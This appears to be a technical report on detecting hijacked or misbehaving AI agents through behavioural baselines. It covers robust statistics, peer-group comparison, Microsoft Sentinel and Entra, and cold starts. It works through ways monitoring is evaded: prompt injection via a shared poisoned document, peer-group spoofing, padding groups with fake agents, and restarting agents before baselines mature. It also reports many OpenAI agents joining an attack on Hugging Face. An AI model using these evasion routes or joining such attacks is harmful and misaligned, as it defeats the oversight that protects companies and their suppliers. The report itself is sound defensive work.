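AWS advises companies to start with general categories (API calls, data access, decisions, errors and resource consumption) and then choose measurements that suit each agent. For a customer-support agent, these might include the number of outgoing emails and the number of searches across several customers' records. AWS suggests tracking commits (saved changes to the code) and executed commands for a coding agent, and queries and joins between tables for a data-analysis agent.

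AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* adds that monitoring delays and error rates is not enough, because subtle changes first appear in signals such as how often the agent selects each tool or passes a case to a person. For the invoice agent, useful metrics would include how many different suppliers' bank details it reads per invoice, how many new recipients it emails and what share of invoices it passes to a clerk.

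Sharif's draft standard takes a more uniform approach. Its minimal baseline record contains:

- the number of events per minute, with the mean, standard deviation and several percentiles;
- the mix of event categories, such as tool calls, payments and delegation;
- the number of different tools used per unit of time;
- the token or computing cost per task;
- how concentrated payments are among recipients;
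- the agent's peer groups, and its usual hours and days where relevant.

Each agent needs one such baseline for a short period, ideally 24 hours, and another for a long period, ideally 90 days.

This minimal record would give little warning of the bank-details theft. It has no fields for bytes sent, records read or destinations other than payment recipients. The hijacked agent would use its normal tools, and database searches and emails would both count as tool calls, so the category mix might hardly change. Only the event rate and the cost per task would be likely to rise. The draft does allow developers to add fields.

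The payment measure can also miss a change of recipient. Sharif suggests the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each recipient's share of payments. If the company divides its payments equally among 50 suppliers, the index is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02. If an attacker redirects one supplier's payments to their own account, there are still 50 recipients with equal shares, so the index remains 0.02. A system would need a list of known recipients to detect the change.

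### Means, medians and one old outlier

The simplest way to score a measurement x is the ordinary z-score, the number of standard deviations between x and the mean of past runs:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the invoice agent sends scanned documents to suppliers when prices disagree. In ten such runs, it sent 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16 and 90 megabytes (MB). The 90 MB run was harmless because the supplier had asked for a whole quarter's delivery notes. Now the agent sends 60 MB in one run, about four times the usual amount. The mean of the first ten runs is 21.2 MB and the standard deviation is 24.2 MB, so the new run is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and an alert set at two or three would miss it.

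The one large run raised both the mean and the standard deviation. Without it, the mean would be 13.6 MB, the standard deviation would be 1.7 MB, and the new run would score almost 28. Oracle's *Modified Z-Score* gives this sensitivity to outliers as a reason to use medians instead.

The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the past values from their own median:

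robust z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The median of the ten runs is 14 MB. Their distances from it are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 76, so the MAD is 1.5 MB. The new run scores 0.6745 × (60 − 14) / 1.5, or about 20.7. The 90 MB run has little effect, because the MAD would still be 1.5 MB if that run had sent 900 MB. The constant 0.6745 puts the result on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score. Packt's *Detecting outliers using a modified z-score* explains that it comes from the 75th percentile of the normal distribution. Half of that distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre.

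Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommended treating a value as an outlier if its robust score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. In this example, that would flag every run above 21.8 MB, which a supplier dispute with two extra scans might exceed. Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* warns that the method can be too aggressive with values that are not extremely different. A system can also require a minimum rise, such as 20 MB, before it treats a high score as important. For token counts, which have a long tail of very large runs, it can score the logarithm of the count, so that each doubling raises the score by the same amount.

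Using a median doesn't solve the problem if the range still depends on the standard deviation. AWS publishes a formula for companies that want to calculate a normal range themselves, with an upper limit of the median plus three standard deviations. For the ten runs, that limit would be above 80 MB, so the 60 MB run would still pass. CloudWatch's own model has a normal range that extends two standard deviations from the expected value by default, according to AWS. Users can exclude chosen periods from the model's training data, which would help if they remembered to exclude the 90 MB run.

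### When most values are identical

The MAD fails when an agent is very consistent. Statistics By Jim notes that the MAD can equal zero when at least half of the values are the same. Suppose the invoice agent sent one email in nine of its last ten dispute runs and two in the other. The median is 1 and the MAD is 0, so the formula divides by zero. If the system treats the result as infinite, every run with two emails gets the highest possible score, even though one of the last ten runs also sent two.

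Some software switches to the mean absolute deviation when this happens. Here the mean distance from the median is 0.1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.125 in normally distributed data. A run with two emails would then score 8, which is still too high for something that happens in one run in ten. Setting a minimum value for the spread would help, but for small whole numbers it is simpler to use the frequency of each number in past runs.

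An empirical quantile does this for any measurement and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If r of n past runs were at least as large as the new one, the estimated chance of such a run is:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

The run with two emails gets 2/11, or 18%, which is no cause for concern. The 60 MB run also gets 2/11, because one of the ten past runs was larger. This is a fair estimate from so little data, but the method needs a long history to produce low values. It needs at least 999 past runs to produce a value as low as one in a thousand. The invoice agent takes about five days to accumulate that many if all its invoices are included. Quantiles also ignore how far a run exceeds the past maximum, so runs of 91 MB and 9,000 MB would get the same value if both were larger than anything in the history.

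### Counts with more spread than chance

The Poisson distribution is a common starting point for counts such as records read. It describes independent events that occur at a steady rate, and its variance equals its mean. If the invoice agent reads an average of ten records per invoice, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, and only about one invoice in 21,000 should involve 25 or more records.

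Disputed invoices make the actual counts much less uniform. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra parameter, k:

variance = μ + μ²/k

Here μ is the mean, and a smaller k means more spread. If the variance of past runs is 60 instead of 10, k is 2. About one run in 18 would then reach 25 records, or about eleven runs a day if the agent handles 200 invoices daily. A system that used the Poisson distribution would treat each of these runs as something that should happen once in a hundred days.

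The extra spread also makes small thefts harder to notice. If an injected instruction made the agent read 15 extra records, the run would often still fall within the normal range.

### The mix of tools

A hijacked run can also use familiar tools in unfamiliar proportions. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two sets of proportions, here the agent's past tool use, p, and its tool use in the new run, q. It first takes the average for each tool, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, and then measures how far each set lies from that average:

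JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Terms with a proportion of zero count as zero. The result is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for sets with no tools in common, and it stays finite when the agent uses a tool for the first time.

Suppose database lookups normally make up 50% of the agent's calls, mailbox reads 20%, accounting entries 20% and outgoing emails 10%. A hijacked run of 40 calls, with 36 lookups, two mailbox reads and two emails, has a divergence of 0.18. A clean invoice run with four lookups, one mailbox read and one accounting entry has a divergence of 0.06 because the agent sent no email. Short runs can easily have uneven proportions, so a system should compare each result with past runs of similar length.

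The measure also ignores the order and content of the calls. If the hijacked agent performed its usual steps with another supplier's details in the email, the divergence would be zero.

### Lookback periods in Microsoft Sentinel

According to Microsoft's reference, Microsoft Sentinel uses a separate lookback period for each check. Sentinel rebuilds the baseline each time it uses one.

| Check on a user's activity | Days of history |
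|---|---|
| First use of an action, application or resource | 180 |
| Action, application or resource uncommon for this user | 10 |
| First connection from a country | 90 |
| First connection from a device, browser or internet provider | 30 |
| Unusually high volume of similar operations | 7 |
| Unusual number of devices added or deleted | 5 |

If the invoice agent opens an archive once a year for the annual accounts, the archive will look new every time, because the last visit was more than 180 days ago. An archive it opens every quarter won't look new, but it could still count as uncommon, because the ten-day history won't include the previous visit. The month-end rush may appear as a high volume of operations, because the previous rush falls outside the seven-day period.

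An agent may have no meaningful browser or home country for these checks to use. But Sentinel can also analyse sign-ins by service principals and managed identities, the accounts that programs use in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft labels both data sources as previews.

Microsoft presents most of the results as true-or-false values, such as whether an action is uncommon for this user. Analysts can combine several of them in a short query without calculating a baseline. But Microsoft doesn't disclose how rare an action must be to count as uncommon, or how large a burst must be to count as high volume. It says Sentinel maintains these thresholds automatically, and that its machine-learning models don't correspond one-to-one to the individual values.

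Microsoft lists some common false positives, including automated accounts that act infrequently or from new infrastructure, and planned migrations. It also says that Sentinel doesn't model every operation in Amazon's cloud and keeps separate baselines for each data source. An agent that works in both Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds would therefore have at least two baselines, which an analyst would have to connect by hand.

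### Microsoft Entra's agent detections

Two Microsoft Entra detections, "unfamiliar resource access" and "sign-in spike", compare an agent with its own history. Both run offline, so they don't evaluate a sign-in while it is happening. Entra's other detections rely on different evidence, such as an administrator's report that an attacker has taken over the agent.

Sign-ins are a rough measure of how much work an agent does. If all thirty copies of the invoice agent share one identity, a busy month-end could cause a spike in sign-ins without an attack. An agent can also use one access token for many database queries until the token expires, so a hijacked agent could read 5,000 records without signing in again. Entra normally issues tokens for a whole application or service, so its sign-in logs might not show that an agent had started reading a different table in the same database. Detecting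 that would require the database's own logs.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify how much history these detections use, how many extra sign-ins make a spike, or whether a resource that the agent used once three months ago counts as unfamiliar. It also doesn't specify whether Entra adjusts the number of sign-ins for the agent's workload. A customer can see that Entra flagged an agent but can't predict which behaviour it would flag.

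Sharif's draft discloses more about its scoring but leaves much of the calculation to developers. It combines the event rate, event category, choice of tool and agreement with the agent's peers into one score from 0 to 1. Developers choose the weights and must disclose them to the organisations that receive the alerts. A score of 1 represents the largest deviation seen during the baseline period, so an old outlier could make later attacks look less serious, as the 90 MB run did for the ordinary z-score.

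## Comparing an agent with its peers

An agent's own history shows whether a run is unusual for that agent, but not whether the job itself has changed or whether the agent has behaved wrongly since its first day. Comparing the agent with others that do the same job can help with both.

Suppose the company moves its contracts to a new archive over a weekend. On Monday, all thirty copies of the invoice agent open the new archive, and a system with a separate baseline for each copy flags all thirty. Comparing the copies shows that they all did the same thing, so the visits are probably part of the job. Suppose instead that one copy has always had a faulty setting and reads 60 records for each invoice. That looks normal against its own history but high against the other 29 copies, which read about ten.

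| | Peers do the same | Peers don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual for this agent** | Probably ordinary work | A long-standing fault, a theft that began before the monitoring, or a specialised job |
| **Unusual for this agent** | A change in the job, or an attack on the whole group | The strongest sign that something is wrong with this agent |

A system can still use the robust z-score, but take the median and spread from the other copies' values on the same day instead of from the agent's past. The month-end rush then affects the score less, because it raises every copy's workload at once. The system can also use the group's baseline for a new copy that has no history.

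### Peer group analysis in fraud detection

The method comes from banking. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) explain that an account's expected behaviour can be based on its own past or on similar accounts. For the term "peer group analysis", they cite their 2001 paper from a credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh. Their review also describes a system that used the idea before it had this name, built by Major and Riedinger in 1992 to look for healthcare fraud by comparing cases with those they should most resemble.

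Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tried the method on real card accounts from British banks. For each account, they calculated the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how evenly the transactions were spread over different kinds of merchant. They did this for each of eight parts of the training period, which gave 24 numbers per account. An account's peers were the 100 active accounts with the most similar numbers.

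Every midnight, the system summarised the last seven days of each account's activity and compared it with the same seven days for its peers. It used the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here y is the account's list of measurements, μ is its peers' average, and C is the peers' covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together. The system flagged an account if d was above a chosen threshold.

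The matrix matters because two modest deviations can be suspicious in combination. Suppose that the invoice agent's database lookups and accounting entries have a correlation of 0.9 across its copies, since a busy copy does more of both. For two measurements that are a and b standard deviations from the peers' average, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

A busy copy that is two standard deviations above average on both lookups and accounting entries has a distance of 2.1, while one that is two above on lookups but two below on accounting entries has a distance of 8.9. The second copy is reading many records and matching few invoices, which is what a theft of bank details might look like, though neither count would stand out much by itself.

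Weston and colleagues had four months of data on about 4,000 accounts. All had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months, and fraudsters used 6% of them in the fourth. To check that the method did more than find extreme spenders, they compared it with a version that treated every other account as a peer. They concluded that peer groups could be used to find frauds that were not outliers in the whole population.

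These were busy accounts with a clean history, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system works on accounts with few transactions. The system also ignored accounts that were inactive on the day of the check, so it could not flag a long silence as suspicious. Detecting an agent that stops working, or whose logs stop arriving, would need a separate check.

Weston and colleagues also warned that peer groups don't work for every account. They measured a group's quality by averaging the squared distance between an account and its peers over time, after rescaling the data to make different periods comparable. A small average means the account and its peers have behaved similarly. A company could do the same for its agents, and compare those without good peers only with their own history. An agent that prepares the annual financial statements, for example, may have no counterpart.

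Agents resemble machines as well as account holders. *Fault mining using peer group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2012) proposes the method for finding faults in large numbers of devices, again by first identifying devices that have behaved alike.

### Declared groups

The simplest way to form a peer group is to use what the company already knows. A bank can group employees by job description, and a company can group agents by type, workspace, owner or permissions. Sharif's draft standard similarly defines a peer group as agents that share a purpose, deployment, framework or role.

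Type is usually a better basis for a peer group than workspace, owner or permissions, because differences between copies of the invoice agent should come mainly from the invoices they receive. Agents that share a workspace have access to the same data but may do different jobs. A shared owner may mean very little, since one developer can own both the invoice agent and an agent that books meeting rooms. Permissions show what agents can reach, but two agents with identical permissions may use different parts of them.

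Company directories are often incomplete or out of date. In *Who Do I Belong To?*, Lin (2016), Exabeam's chief data scientist, found that properties such as department or job title were typically available for 50% to 90% of human users. People also change roles without anyone updating the directory. An agent's type is easier to record because software creates the agent from a definition, but the record can still become wrong if someone edits one copy's instructions and leaves its type and version unchanged.

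A single group also misses part of the picture. A Spanish invoice agent with mistaken access to the German workspace may look perfectly normal among invoice agents, and only a comparison with the German workspace's other agents would show that it doesn't belong there. Lin therefore recommends several groups for each user, and points out three problems with this:

- The groups can disagree, as they do for the misplaced invoice agent.
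- Users with more groups receive more scrutiny. If each comparison wrongly flags 1% of normal runs, and the errors are independent, an agent with one group has a false positive rate of 1% and an agent with four groups has a rate of 3.9%.
- Small groups raise more alerts, because behaviour that looks odd among five colleagues may be common in the whole department.

### Peers from shared memberships

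Microsoft Sentinel instead ranks each user's 20 closest peers by shared memberships, such as security groups and mailing lists, and gives small groups more weight. Two people on a five-person project list probably have more similar jobs than two people who share only the all-staff list.

Microsoft says that the weights come from TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a method from text search. A search engine uses it to give a rare word more influence than "the" or "and". Here, each group plays the part of a word. Microsoft doesn't publish its exact formula, but the usual weight for a group with n members in a population of N is ln(N/n). A company with 1,000 agents could use it as follows:

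| Shared group | Members | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 1,000 | ln(1) = 0 |
| Workspace | 50 | ln(20) = 3.0 |
| Agent type | 5 | ln(200) = 5.3 |

In a simple version of the ranking, the score for two agents is the sum of the weights of the groups they share. The group of all agents adds nothing to the score, because every pair of agents shares it. Two agents score 5.3 if they share only a type, 3.0 if they share only a workspace, and 8.3 if they share both.

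The ranking can look more precise than it is. Suppose an agent has four fellow copies, two in its workspace and two elsewhere. These four take the top places in its list of 20 peers. The other 16 places go to agents from the workspace that do other jobs, and the choice among them is arbitrary because 47 such agents are tied at 3.0. If a system gave all 20 peers equal weight, four-fifths of the comparison would be with agents that do other jobs.

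A small group can also have nothing to do with the agents' work. If five unrelated agents send their error messages to the same mailing list, that list gets a weight of 5.3, the same as a shared type.

Sentinel's documentation does not show that this ranking covers AI agents. Microsoft says Sentinel profiles users, hosts, addresses and applications over time and against peer groups, but its 2024 reference page for the ranking, *UserPeerAnalytics*, describes only peers of users. Each row contains the identifiers and names of a user and one peer, along with the peer's rank. In the table, "agent" means a program that collects logs.

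An agent with its own user account in Microsoft's directory might appear in the ranking if Sentinel treats that account like any other, but the documentation doesn't address this. The table also leaves out the weights and the shared groups, so an analyst can't see why one user ranks above another. A company could calculate a similar ranking for agents from its own records of their types and workspaces, and store the reasons for each agent's rank.

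### Peers from behaviour

A system can also group agents by what they do. The credit card study did this, and Exabeam has described a version that combines behaviour with declared groups. Lin starts by measuring the distance between each pair of users, for example by comparing how often they open the same resources. A user's degree of membership in a group depends on the user's distances to all its members, and the simplest way to calculate it is to average them. A user can belong strongly to one group and weakly to another, and both degrees can change as the user's work changes. Exabeam then gives more weight to alerts from groups the user strongly belongs to.

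Lin writes that the same need for several groups applies to "any entity", so the method could extend to agents. Suppose the invoice agent also answers suppliers' questions about late payments, which makes it partly a support agent. Its distance from each other agent could be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two agents' use of resources. If the average divergence is 0.1 from the invoice agents and 0.6 from the support agents, its degrees of membership could be 1 minus each average, which gives 0.9 and 0.4.

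Suppose the agent sends an unusual number of emails. Its anomaly score is 4 against the invoice agents and 1 against the support agents, so the weighted average is (0.9 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) / 1.3, or 3.1. If the agent later spends most of its time on suppliers' questions and its degrees of membership swap, the same emails score 1.9. Exabeam's actual formula may differ, because Lin gives the average only as an example.

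The same distances can show whether a declared group is worth using. If its members don't behave alike, the group has low cohesion, and Lin suggests discarding groups whose cohesion is below a threshold. Clustering agents by behaviour can also reveal undeclared groups, such as agents from three departments that all summarise contracts.

An agent's behavioural group, unlike its declared group, can change when the agent is hijacked. If a hijacked invoice agent starts copying whole databases, a system that constantly regroups agents might move it in with the backup agents, for which copying databases is normal. Weston and colleagues avoided this by forming their groups from earlier months and then testing later behaviour. That doesn't help if two copies of an agent have had the same faulty setting since they started, because each will look like the other's closest peer. For agents, it seems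 safer to start with the declared type and use behaviour to check that its members are alike.

### How the choice of group changes the result

Suppose a workspace contains ten invoice agents that each move about 10 MB a day and ten reporting agents that each move about 500 MB. An eleventh invoice agent moves 300 MB. That is thirty times what the other invoice agents usually move, so any reasonable threshold would flag it.

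The 300 MB transfer looks ordinary when compared with all twenty agents. Ten of their values are near 10 MB and ten are near 500 MB, so the median is about 255 MB and a typical agent is about 245 MB away from it. The transfer's robust z-score is only about 0.1, far below the usual threshold of 3.5. The score is low because the transfer is close to the median, which is far from every agent's value.

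If the group instead has twelve ordinary invoice agents and eight reporting agents, the median falls to around 10 MB and the typical distance from it falls to a few megabytes. The system would now flag the 300 MB transfer, but it would also flag all eight reporting agents every day for doing their normal work.

A narrower group is the obvious remedy, but it has fewer peers. If a system uses an empirical quantile to compare a single day's value with the peers' values, the lowest possible result is 20% with four peers and 3% with 29. With four peers, even the most extreme value looks like a one-in-five-day event. The median of a small group also varies more from day to day, because one peer with a heavy workload can change it.

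A company choosing a peer group has to trade the group's size against how similar its agents are. Five copies of the same agent are very similar but provide few values to compare. Fifty agents in a workspace provide more values, but each is less informative because the agents differ more. A better measurement can make the choice easier. For example, German and Spanish invoice agents may handle very different numbers of invoices, but if both read about ten records per invoice, a system that compares this ratio can group them together. The system can also use many past runs from each peer instead of one value a day, although runs by the same copy are not fully independent.

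Group size matters less when the deviation is large. If an agent reads 5,000 records per invoice and its four peers each read ten, the group is too small to estimate how rare that behaviour is, but an analyst would hardly need the estimate to decide to investigate.

### When many agents change together

A peer comparison assumes that most of the group is healthy. Weston and colleagues describe two problems that arise when some of an account's peers are already fraudulent. In masking, the fraudulent peers increase the group's spread, so another fraudulent account no longer stands out. In swamping, they pull the average towards themselves and make honest accounts look abnormal. To address this, the researchers kept only the 75% of peers that had stayed closest to their own peer groups at the time.

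Peer comparison works if fraud affects a minority of accounts, which is a fair assumption for cardholders. A thief who steals one customer's card doesn't usually change how thousands of others shop. Copies of an agent are much less independent. They share a model and instructions, and often read the same documents, so a single cause can change all of them at once. An attacker could put a hidden instruction in a contract that every copy consults, or a new version of the model could follow instructions that the old one ignored.

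Suppose each of the thirty copies of the invoice agent has a 5% chance of being hijacked on a given day. If the hijackings were independent, the chance that more than half the copies would be hijacked on the same day would be less than one in a trillion. If the only danger is a poisoned document that all thirty read, and such a document arrives on 5% of days, the chance is 5%.

The median fails when extreme values reach half of the group. If healthy copies read about ten records per invoice and hijacked ones read about 500, the result depends on how many are hijacked:

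| Hijacked copies out of 30 | Median | What the system flags |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | About 10 | The hijacked copies |
| 15 | About 255 | Nothing |
| 16 | About 500 | The healthy copies |

Keeping only the 75% of copies closest to the centre would make the last case worse. The hijacked copies would be the closest, so the system would discard about eight healthy copies and calculate its baseline from the rest.

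The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, or 58%, had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. If joining changed a measurement such as the number of outside addresses contacted, the median for all 1,200 agents would have fallen within the attackers' range once more than 600 had joined. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out could then have looked abnormal. A comparison made when only a few agents had joined might still have identified the attackers. This is a calculation from METR's two counts, not a test of a UEBA system.

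The problem doesn't make peer comparison useless, but a system needs reference points outside the group. It can compare the whole group with:

- **Other groups.** If the Spanish invoice agents start to read 500 records per invoice and the German ones don't, the difference reveals a problem in the Spanish workspace. This fails if both groups read the same poisoned document.
- **The group's own past.** A median that rises from ten to 500 overnight is suspicious even if every copy agrees. The rise alone doesn't show whether an attacker or a software update caused it.
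- **Fixed limits.** The company can decide that no invoice ever requires the bank details of more than five suppliers. An attack can't move this limit by changing the agents' behaviour, but someone has to choose it and keep it up to date.

Recording what share of a group deviates at the same time also helps an analyst decide where to look. If one copy in thirty changes, the analyst should start with that copy's inputs and credentials. If twenty change within an hour, it makes more sense to look for a shared document, model or setting, and to raise one alert for the group instead of twenty.

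### False claims of membership

An attacker may also try to choose the group an agent is compared with. If a hijacked invoice agent could label itself a reporting agent, a 300 MB transfer would look normal. Sharif calls this peer-group spoofing. An attacker could instead add fake agents to the real group. If the group had 29 healthy copies and one hijacked copy, adding 29 fakes that behave like the hijacked one would give the attacker 30 of the 59 agents, and the median would fall among their values.

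Sharif's draft tries to prevent both by requiring a signed attestation for each group, in which an authority lists the group's identifier and purpose, every member's identifier, the issuer and the attestation's validity dates. The analysis system has to check the signature before it accepts an agent as a member, and the authority must be able to revoke the membership. The system therefore disregards any label an agent gives itself. Detection rules should also respond when one keyholder rapidly creates many new agents.

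The attestation is only as reliable as the authority that signs it. The draft leaves companies to establish separately which authorities they trust, typically through the operator of an agent registry. An intruder who controls the authority, or can get it to register new agents, could still fill a group with fake agents.

Listing every member is also awkward when agents start and stop often. If each copy has its own identifier, the authority has to sign a new list whenever the company starts another copy, which could happen many times an hour at the end of the month. If all thirty copies share an identifier, the list stays short, but it no longer limits how many copies can claim to belong to the group.

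A valid signature doesn't show that the agents in the group are comparable. An authority could sign a list that mixes invoice agents with reporting agents, and the 300 MB transfer would again go unnoticed.

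## Scoring agents that have little or no history

A cold start is the state of an entity with too little history for a system to compare it with its own past. The system can instead compare a new agent with a baseline from its peer group, and many agents need a peer baseline for as long as they exist. If a company starts thirty new copies of an invoice agent at the end of the month and deletes them two days later, no copy runs long enough to build up a useful history.

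### Maturity periods

Exabeam usually observes an entity for roughly 14 days before its baseline can raise alerts, but this maturity period depends on the detection rule. Some rules can fire at once, and others only after 7, 14 or 28 days. The delay reduces false positives, because a baseline built on someone's first two days would make much of the third day look strange.

An agent that runs for only a few hours or days never reaches maturity, so rules that require maturity never fire. Exabeam acknowledges this gap and considers it inherent in any method that learns from history. Rules that look for known bad patterns, such as common prompt-injection phrases, still work on the first day, but they don't help much when a hijacked agent reads bank details it is allowed to read.

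Exabeam is inconsistent about agents that have their own user accounts. In one scenario, it says baselining "applies immediately" to such an agent, but elsewhere it says the agent must go through the same maturity period as a person. For a new agent, only the second statement can be right, because an account gives the system somewhere to keep a history but the agent still has to produce one.

Learning periods vary between products. According to Microsoft's *anomalies reference*, Sentinel's customisable anomaly rules typically train for 7 to 21 days. Tools that monitor containers, the isolated packages in which much business software runs, are quicker. Check Point's *Kubernetes Runtime Protection* and Rapid7's *Deploy and manage Kubernetes cluster sensors* both give a default learning period of 24 hours. Palo Alto Networks describes one hour of learning followed by a 24-hour trial, with another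 day of learning if the behaviour changes. These tools mainly record which programs a container starts and what it connects to, and ordinary software shows most of this behaviour quickly. An agent that runs for only half an hour would still finish before any of these learning periods ended.

A period measured in days can also be too short, because an agent that runs once a night has completed only 14 runs after two weeks. An attacker who can start new agents could replace each one before its seventh day, so that none ever becomes mature.

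### How many runs a score needs

Shortening the maturity period would let the rules fire, but they would have little data to work from. After n past runs, the smallest possible empirical p-value (the estimated chance of a run at least this large) is 1/(n + 1). If the runs are interchangeable and there are no ties, a new normal run has exactly this chance of being the largest so far.

| Past runs | Smallest possible p-value |
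|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 14 | 6.7% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Even with 999 past runs, a threshold set to flag one run in 1,000 depends entirely on the highest score among them. With 9,999 past runs, it would depend on the tenth-highest score, which is much more stable.

A detector with little history can flag too many normal events. InfraSight's *Anomaly Detection* documents a small open-source tool that keeps a separate model for each container, uses the first 50 events as a warm-up, and then flags events that score above the 99th percentile of earlier scores. If its filter starts with those 50 scores, the threshold can't be higher than the largest of them. A normal event then has at least a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the threshold, so the tool would at first flag about 2% or more of normal events, rather than the 1% that the 99th percentile suggests.

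A z-score can be very high after only ten runs, as it was for the 60 MB transfer. But turning that score into a probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and ten runs are too few to check that assumption.

### "First time seen" rules

Some rules need no statistics and raise an alert the first time an entity does something, such as using a tool or opening a database. Exabeam has rules for the first time a user successfully invokes an agent's tool, creates or shares an agent, or tries to run a script through an AI system. A first-time action can be informative when the entity has a long history, but a new entity does everything for the first time.

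The invoice agent uses a mailbox, a database, an accounting system and a supplier's address. If 1,000 new instances each trigger one alert for each of these, the company gets 4,000 alerts from normal work. Combining weak signals, which Exabeam recommends, could make this worse, because a new agent produces several weak signals within its first minute.

The alerts continue after the first few runs. Suppose 2% of invoices are in a foreign currency and require an exchange-rate table, and each of the thirty new copies handles 50 invoices at the end of the month. The chance that a new copy needs the table at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so about 19 copies will open it for the first time that day.

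The opposite policy is to learn everything and flag nothing. Red Hat's *Evaluating security risks* describes how its container security product does this for the first hour, adding every new program to the baseline and treating none as a risk. If an attacker runs a program during that hour, it becomes part of the baseline too. After the hour, the product shows unfamiliar programs as risks, but by default they don't trigger a violation until an administrator locks the baseline or turns on automatic locking.

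A better rule checks whether an action is new for the agent's type as well as for the instance. Other copies of the agent have opened the exchange-rate table many times, so a new copy's first visit needs no alert. If no copy has ever opened the payroll database, the first visit should raise an alert, even if the copy is new. Microsoft Sentinel similarly checks whether a user is performing an action for the first time and, using 180 days of history, whether the action is uncommon among the user's peers.

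### Three kinds of new agent

How much a new agent can borrow depends on what is new about it.

The easiest new agent to score is another copy of one that already runs in the same workspace. It has the same model, instructions and tools, and it works on the same data, so the baseline for that type of agent should fit it from the first tool call, unless the model or instructions have just changed.

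A company may also deploy an established type of agent in a new workspace. If the company buys a French subsidiary and gives it the invoice agent, the number of tool calls per invoice and the mix of tools will probably stay similar. The supplier addresses and database tables won't, and using the German list as the baseline would flag almost every French email. French orders might also be spread over two tables, so the agent has to read fifteen records per invoice instead of ten. The system should start with the existing baseline for how the agent works, widen the range it treats as normal, and learn the destinations from scratch or take them from the subsidiary's supplier register.

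A new type of agent is much harder to score. When the company first deploys an agent that negotiates payment dates, there are no earlier runs of that type to use as a baseline. The most similar agent may be the invoice agent, which also reads supplier records and sends email, but the two have different jobs, and a negotiation may take ten emails where an invoice query takes one. Until the new type has a history, the company has to rely on tests, declarations and fixed limits.

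These cases need different treatment, but a system that receives only identifiers can't distinguish them. A thirty-first copy of the invoice agent and the first copy of the negotiating agent both appear as unfamiliar names. The record made when an agent starts therefore needs to include its type and workspace.

### Pooling runs by type

Suppose the company starts a new instance for each invoice, so that 1,000 instances a day each complete one half-hour run. Each instance ends after its only run, so it has no past runs while it is active. But the agent type gains 1,000 runs a day, so after one day it has enough to produce a p-value of one in 1,000.

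Container security used this approach before anyone applied it to AI agents. In 2019, SiliconANGLE's *Sysdig adds machine learning-based runtime profiling to improve Kubernetes monitoring* reported that Sysdig learned a profile for each container image, the template from which identical containers start. The profile covered normal programs, file activity, network behaviour and requests to the operating system.

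Several products do the same at the workload level in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, which it creates and deletes as demand changes. A Deployment is the lasting definition from which it makes a set of identical pods. Red Hat keeps a baseline for each type of container in a deployment, Check Point keeps one for each group of pods, and Deckhouse, a Kubernetes platform, combines observations from all the pods in a workload.

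Pooling works well when the instances do the same job and the system assigns work to them more or less at random. One copy's past runs then say as much about another copy's next run as about its own. It works less well in three situations:

- **The runs share a cause.** A thousand runs from one Tuesday don't show what happens at the end of the month, and if they all read the same document, they are far from independent. In the instructions for an earlier tool called KubeCop, the security company ARMO advised learning for at least 12 hours in production, and sometimes 24 to cover tasks that recur daily. A busy type needs a minimum number of days as well as a minimum number of runs.
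- **The instances specialise.** One copy may handle a single large supplier whose invoices always take forty steps. The vendor AgentLair (2026) argues that monitoring needs a baseline for each instance, "Not per agent type". That is reasonable for a long-lived specialist, but impossible for an agent that exists for half an hour.
- **The tasks vary.** A general assistant may look up a phone number in one run and analyse a year of sales in the next. Palo Alto Networks makes a similar point about containers that run Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, which are hard to model because their work changes so much.

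A company can divide a varied agent type by task, but this brings back some of the cold-start problem. If 1,000 runs are split evenly across twenty tasks, each task has only 50 runs, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to 2%.

### Combining the type's history with the instance's own

The system can combine the type's baseline with the instance's, starting with the type's and giving the instance's own behaviour more weight as evidence accumulates. The gamma–Poisson model does this for counts such as tool calls.

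Let λ be an instance's average number of calls per minute. The model uses a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b to describe how λ varied across past instances of the type. The distribution's mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². If past instances averaged 4 calls a minute and their rates had a variance of 2, then b = 4/2 = 2 and a = 4 × 2 = 8. The variance should measure only real differences between instances, so the company first has to subtract the part that comes from chance, which is 4/30, or about 0.13, for instances observed for 30 minutes.

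Once λ is fixed, the model treats the number of calls in t minutes, y, as a Poisson count with mean λt. Bayes' rule combines the type's history (the prior) with the new observation by multiplying them:

prior ∝ λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bλ)

likelihood ∝ λʸ e^(−tλ)

posterior ∝ λᵃ⁺ʸ⁻¹ e^(−(b + t)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, with shape a + y and rate b + t. The type's history therefore counts as much as 8 calls observed over 2 minutes.

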